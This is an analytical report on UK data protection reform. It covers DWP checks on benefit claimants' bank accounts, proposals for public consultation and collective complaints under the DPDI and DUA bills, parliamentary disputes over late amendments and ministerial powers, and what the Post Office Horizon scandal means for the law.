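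The DWP now sends a bank an "eligibility verification notice", which lists the signs to look for. Which?'s *Can the DWP check your bank account?* gives examples such as savings above £16,000 (the limit for Universal Credit) and more than four weeks abroad while receiving Pension Credit. The bank must check the account that receives the benefit and any others the customer holds there. If it finds a match, it gives the DWP the holder's name, date of birth, sort code and account number. It may also have to report how much money the account holds and the date of a transaction abroad, but it cannot share full statements or spending details, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Department for Work and Pensions issues first Eligibility Verification Notice*.

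DWP's *Code of practice on eligibility verification notices* allows the department to ask for this information only if it considers the request necessary and proportionate. Staff must review the case before a match can change anyone's benefit. If their review is meaningful, the new rules on solely automated decisions will not apply.

The scheme is still at an early stage. Rhodes reported on 31 October 2026 that the DWP had issued its first notice to a bank. In a written answer on 9 November, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister told MPs that the department was in a "test-and-learn phase" before expanding the checks. The power covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. Ministers would need Parliament's approval to add other benefits, and the Act rules out the State Pension, which partly answers Lord Bassam's complaint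 about its reach.

Reports that the government has abandoned bank checks probably concern a different plan from the checks in the 2025 Act. On the day of the minister's answer, Lynch's *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (2026) reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a proposal to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. Jeffery's *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending* (2026) attributed the proposal to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves. Neither article makes clear how the proposal related to the Act. But two days after Lynch's report, IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) still described the Act's checks as being tested.

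The government expects the checks to save £1.2 billion over five years. When an MP asked about the calculation, the minister said the savings could not currently be split between preventing fraud and correcting mistakes by claimants or officials, according to UK Parliament records. Some of the money may therefore come from people who did nothing dishonest, or from the DWP's own errors. Recovering it could still be justified, but the lack of a breakdown weakens the claim that the power is mainly about catching fraudsters.

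### Whether the state needed new powers

Freeguard and Shepley's research weakens the general argument that data protection law was holding back public services. If officials are not using the powers they have, giving them more is unlikely to help much. Freeguard and Shepley warned that a new bill might distract from the real problems and unsettle a legal framework that people were still getting used to. Labour kept impact assessments and data protection officers, as they had advised, but probably more to protect EU adequacy than because of their report.

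New powers may sometimes help, since McEvoy's experience and the faster agreements under the Digital Economy Act both suggest that a clear legal basis can speed up sharing. The shielding service also needed a clear legal basis. Its team first planned to rely on the general "public task" ground, but instead used temporary notices that authorised sharing confidential patient information for Covid purposes. Those notices already existed in law, which supports the research's argument that the framework was adequate, but a similar service might struggle without them outside an emergency.

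The finding applies least to the bank checks, because the DWP did lack the power to make banks search for possible overpayments, and better training or guidance would not have provided it. Parliament had limited the department to cases of suspected fraud, so the question was whether to remove a protection for people not under suspicion. The answer depends partly on how many of the accounts that banks flag involve a wrong payment, a figure the DWP should be able to publish from the current trial.

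## Public consultation, collective complaints and scrutiny by Parliament

Freeguard and Shepley wanted the DPDI Bill to do more to involve citizens, and Connected by Data drafted amendments with the same aim. In December 2022 the group held an event in Parliament on automated decisions and on data in workplaces and schools. Freeguard (2022) wrote up the event in *Ensuring People Have a Say in Future Data Governance*. He presented the bill as an opportunity to govern data "in a more democratic and participatory way", but worried that it undermined existing safeguards. He wrote as "we", so it is safer to read the piece as the group's position. Tennison made the detailed proposals.

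### Four proposals for a public say

Two of the proposals concerned impact assessments, which an organisation must complete before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The DPDI Bill would have replaced these assessments with a lighter "assessment of high risk processing". Tennison set out her proposed amendments in her May 2023 evidence to MPs.

| Proposal | Existing law | DPDI Bill | Amendment sought |
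|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation during assessments | Organisations must seek data subjects' views "where appropriate" | Removed this duty | A duty to consult everyone likely to be affected, or their representatives |
| Publication of assessments | No duty, though the ICO recommends it | No change | A duty to publish, with redactions for commercial interests, public interests or security |
| Collective complaints | Ministers can allow complaints without a named victim, but have not done so | No change | A duty on ministers to use this power |
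| Public interest | Organisations relying on legitimate interests weigh them against the individual's | Kept this test, except for recognised legitimate interests | A duty to weigh the public interest too |

Tennison thought consultation mattered most when people could not realistically refuse, as with an employer's systems or an essential public service. It could also reveal harms that developers had missed. But her amendment kept the existing exception for commercial interests, which an employer could have cited to avoid consulting people. It also did not specify what counted as seeking people's views, so a short online survey might have been enough.

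At a Connected by Data event in December 2023, Mia Leslie of Public Law Project said impact assessments should also be kept because they record what an organisation knew or suspected before it went ahead, which people can use in later legal challenges. She cited the 2020 Bridges case, in which the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not properly assessed how facial recognition would interfere with privacy. According to *Connected Conversation* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the DPDI Bill would have let organisations merely summarise the purposes of their processing, without assessing whether it was proportionate. Most respondents to the government's consultation had opposed removing the assessments.

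Few organisations publish their assessments. Participants at the event could not say whether good examples existed, because assessments usually become public only in disputes. Tennison called publication a small extra step, since only high-risk projects need an assessment. That seems fair for public bodies, but a company could have redacted much of its assessment to protect its commercial interests. Public Law Project proposed a publication duty for public authorities only, which might have revealed nearly as much while affecting far fewer organisations.

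An organisation can already bring a complaint for someone who authorises it to. Tennison wanted unions and consumer groups to be able to complain even when no victim had come forward, because individuals have little power against a government department or a large company. This would help people who do not know that an organisation has misused their data, and employees who are afraid to complain about their employer. Baroness Young supported the idea in the Lords, and the Lords' amendment papers include a clause that would have required it.

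The public interest amendments would have changed the law most. An organisation relying on legitimate interests would have had to consider the public interest as a reason both for and against using data. It would also have needed an assessment if its plans posed a high risk to something such as the economy or the environment, even if no individual was at risk. But the organisation would have made the initial judgement itself, and the amendments did not define the public interest, so a company could easily have argued that its product was good for society.

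### The case for lighter duties

Ministers argued that they could reduce burdens without lowering standards. Viscount Camrose, who took the DPDI Bill through the Lords, told peers that these were not "contradictory objectives", because the work an organisation had to do would depend on the risk its processing posed. Whittingdale contrasted this with the EU's "one-size-fits-all, top-down" approach. Industry supporters agreed. The first misconception listed in techUK's *Common misconceptions about the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* is that the bill would weaken standards.

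The argument works well for record-keeping, where the bill would have spared organisations whose data posed little risk. It works less well for impact assessments, which were already required only for high-risk processing, so any savings would have come from doing less to assess that processing.

The bill also did not define "high-risk processing". Chris Bryant, Labour's shadow minister, wanted to keep the existing definition and said the ICO also wanted one in the legislation. Whittingdale replied that this would restore a burden the government was trying to remove, and MPs rejected Bryant's amendment by 275 votes to 198. A year later, Baroness Jones, by then Labour's minister, argued that the unclear term could have created more work for small businesses. The Conservatives still wanted lighter rules for them. Lord Markham said they should be "wisely careful but not necessarily hyper-careful",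 according to Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2024).

### What Labour dropped and what it left out

Labour's DUA Bill did not replace impact assessments, so organisations must still seek people's views "where appropriate". Labour also dropped the "vexatious or excessive" test for refusing requests, including requests for a copy of one's own data, and kept the existing test of "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In 2023 Labour wanted organisations to provide evidence that a request was vexatious, but ministers thought this could be a burden and was not always appropriate. Camrose told peers in November 2024 that he regretted losing the "vexatious" test, which he said would have stopped people using requests to get around the courts' rules on disclosing documents.

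However, the DUA Bill required an organisation to make only a reasonable and proportionate search for the data. Open Rights Group objected that this would reward poor data management, because an organisation with badly organised records could say a fuller search was too difficult.

The third disputed change that Labour dropped was a power in the DPDI Bill for ministers to relax the direct marketing rules for political parties and candidates. For example, a party could have contacted people it had dealt with before, without their explicit consent, if they had not objected. Whittingdale had earlier suggested that a future government might encourage engagement before an election by "temporarily 'switching off' some of the direct marketing rules". Bryant asked whether anyone else could "smell a rat", but MPs voted 275 to 194 against his attempt to remove the power.

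Neither bill adopted any of the four amendments in the table. Labour dropped a requirement that people complain to the organisation before going to the regulator. This helps individuals but gives unions and consumer groups no new role. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron was disappointed that the DUA Bill also left out a proposal to let people assign their data rights to a third party. She thought communities and smaller businesses could benefit if people pooled their rights this way.

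### The debates of November and December 2023

The government tabled 240 amendments to the DPDI Bill a few days before MPs debated it on 29 November 2023. In the tenth edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, Freeguard described MPs as "furious" about them. He picked out the powers to check benefit claimants' bank accounts and the changes to election marketing as particularly controversial.

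According to a longer, unsigned account from Connected by Data, Bryant was so angry because he had been told at a meeting on 16 November to expect only a few minor, technical amendments. He asked MPs to send the bill back to committee and offered to get it through within a fortnight. Whittingdale said that the committee had already examined the bill in depth and that only "one or two" amendments covered new ground. Bryant lost the vote by 275 to 209, though two Conservatives, David Davis and Marcus Fysh, voted with him.

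There appears to have been more new material than Whittingdale implied. *Overview of expected impact of changes to the DPDI Bill*, a note from DSIT, the department responsible for the bill, counted 18 substantial changes whose effects went beyond the department's original estimates. Many of the 240 amendments were therefore probably routine, but MPs had only one day to consider the important ones. Labour still said it supported the bill and abstained on the final vote. Only seven of its MPs voted against the bank powers.

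The Lords debated the bill on 19 December. In the next edition of Connected by Data's newsletter, Freeguard reported that several Lords were angry and shared many of civil society's complaints, including the late amendments, weaker rights and the risk to EU adequacy. He also quoted Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, who warned the government to expect "a pretty rough passage".

The fuller summary of the debate from Connected by Data, probably also by Freeguard, quotes Lord Bassam calling the late amendments "an affront to our parliamentary system". Verdict reported that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had said the bill came from "a detailed codesign process", but Baroness Bennett told peers that the late changes did not look like codesign. Camrose said the amended bill would bring £10.6 billion in benefits over ten years, double the earlier estimate, and cited support from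 the ICO and industry groups.

Several MPs had hoped the Lords would provide the scrutiny that the Commons could not. Freeguard warned that most changes would have to wait for the report stage, because the Lords committee could amend the bill only by unanimous agreement. The bill never reached that stage, and the last version on UK Parliament's website is the one from the end of committee in April 2024.

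### Ministers' powers to change the law

Peers also objected to the bill's "Henry VIII clauses", which let ministers change Acts of Parliament through regulations. Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. Lord Bassam said Labour had counted more than 40 proposed sets of regulations in the DPDI Bill. In response to concerns about the election rules, Camrose said ministers would have to consult the ICO and others and get Parliament's approval. The government had already agreed in November that ministers would only make recommendations on the regulator's codes of practice, instead of having to approve them.

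In November 2024 Camrose, now in opposition, complained that the DUA Bill left the details of customer data schemes to regulations, and he questioned a clause that let ministers amend other Acts to fit the new one. Baroness Jones answered that the government had "carefully considered each delegated power" and believed each was proportionate. She referred peers to a published memorandum for the reasons. Open Rights Group still warned that the powers had worried people in the EU and could threaten the UK's data adequacy status.

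This objection is stronger for some powers than for others. Data schemes for banking and energy need different technical rules, which ministers may have to update often, and powers to make consequential changes to other Acts are common. It is harder to justify letting ministers redefine meaningful human involvement, because the safeguards for automated decisions depend on it.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

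In January 2024 an ITV drama brought new attention to the Post Office scandal. The Post Office had relied on Horizon, a faulty IT system supplied by Fujitsu, to accuse the people running its branches of theft and false accounting. Almost 1,000 convictions were connected with the system. Connected by Data put the scandal first in its 2024 briefing for the Lords committee, arguing that the DPDI Bill would make similar cases more likely and make it "even harder for campaigners to achieve justice".

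Freeguard told newsletter readers that a new article from the Institute for Government, his former employer, included "a few paragraphs from me on the tech/human angle". *Six lessons government should learn from the Post Office scandal* does not say who wrote each lesson, but the fifth, on why nobody should presume that technology works, closely matches his description. It compares Horizon with the A-level algorithm, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and points to "the very human decisions behind 'technical' failures". It calls for more transparency, better understanding of automated systems in government and the courts, and proper routes to redress. It also criticises the DPDI Bill for proposing to "relax – rather than tighten – data protection requirements" and to reduce rights. If Freeguard wrote this passage, he judged the bill much more firmly than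 he usually did in the newsletter.

The data bills would have done little about the central legal problem in the Horizon cases, a rule of evidence that they did not change. Courts presume that a computer is working properly unless someone shows otherwise, so sub-postmasters had to prove faults in a system they did not control. When peers raised this in November 2024, Baroness Jones said the Post Office had known that its claims about Horizon's reliability were wrong, so the issue was not only computer evidence. She added that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the rule would have far-reaching effects. The government was still considering what to do.

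The rules on automated decisions would probably not have applied either, because people at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. In November 2023 Labour tried to extend the safeguards to partly automated decisions, but MPs rejected the amendment by 273 to 195. Ministers said the change was unnecessary because such decisions already had meaningful human involvement. Horizon shows why that answer is weak: a human decision-maker offers little protection if they trust a faulty system or choose to defend it.

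The "vexatious" test is more relevant. A sub-postmaster in dispute with the Post Office could ask for the data it held about them, and the new test might have made it easier for the Post Office to refuse someone who asked repeatedly or was preparing a court case. However, most evidence of faults at other branches would not have been that person's data. Freeguard linked to a summary by mySociety, which stressed that freedom of information requests were important in uncovering the facts, but a separate law covers those requests.

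Collective complaints would probably have helped more than Connected by Data's other proposals. A group representing sub-postmasters could have shown the ICO a pattern across many branches without asking anyone to put their name to a complaint. But this would have helped only if the ICO acted, and Open Rights Group says it acted on only one of the 25,582 complaints it received from the public in 2024.

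Connected by Data therefore had a stronger case that the DPDI Bill would make justice harder to get than that it would make another Horizon scandal more likely. A better impact assessment might have identified some risks before Horizon was introduced, but it could not have made the Post Office admit the faults it later knew about.
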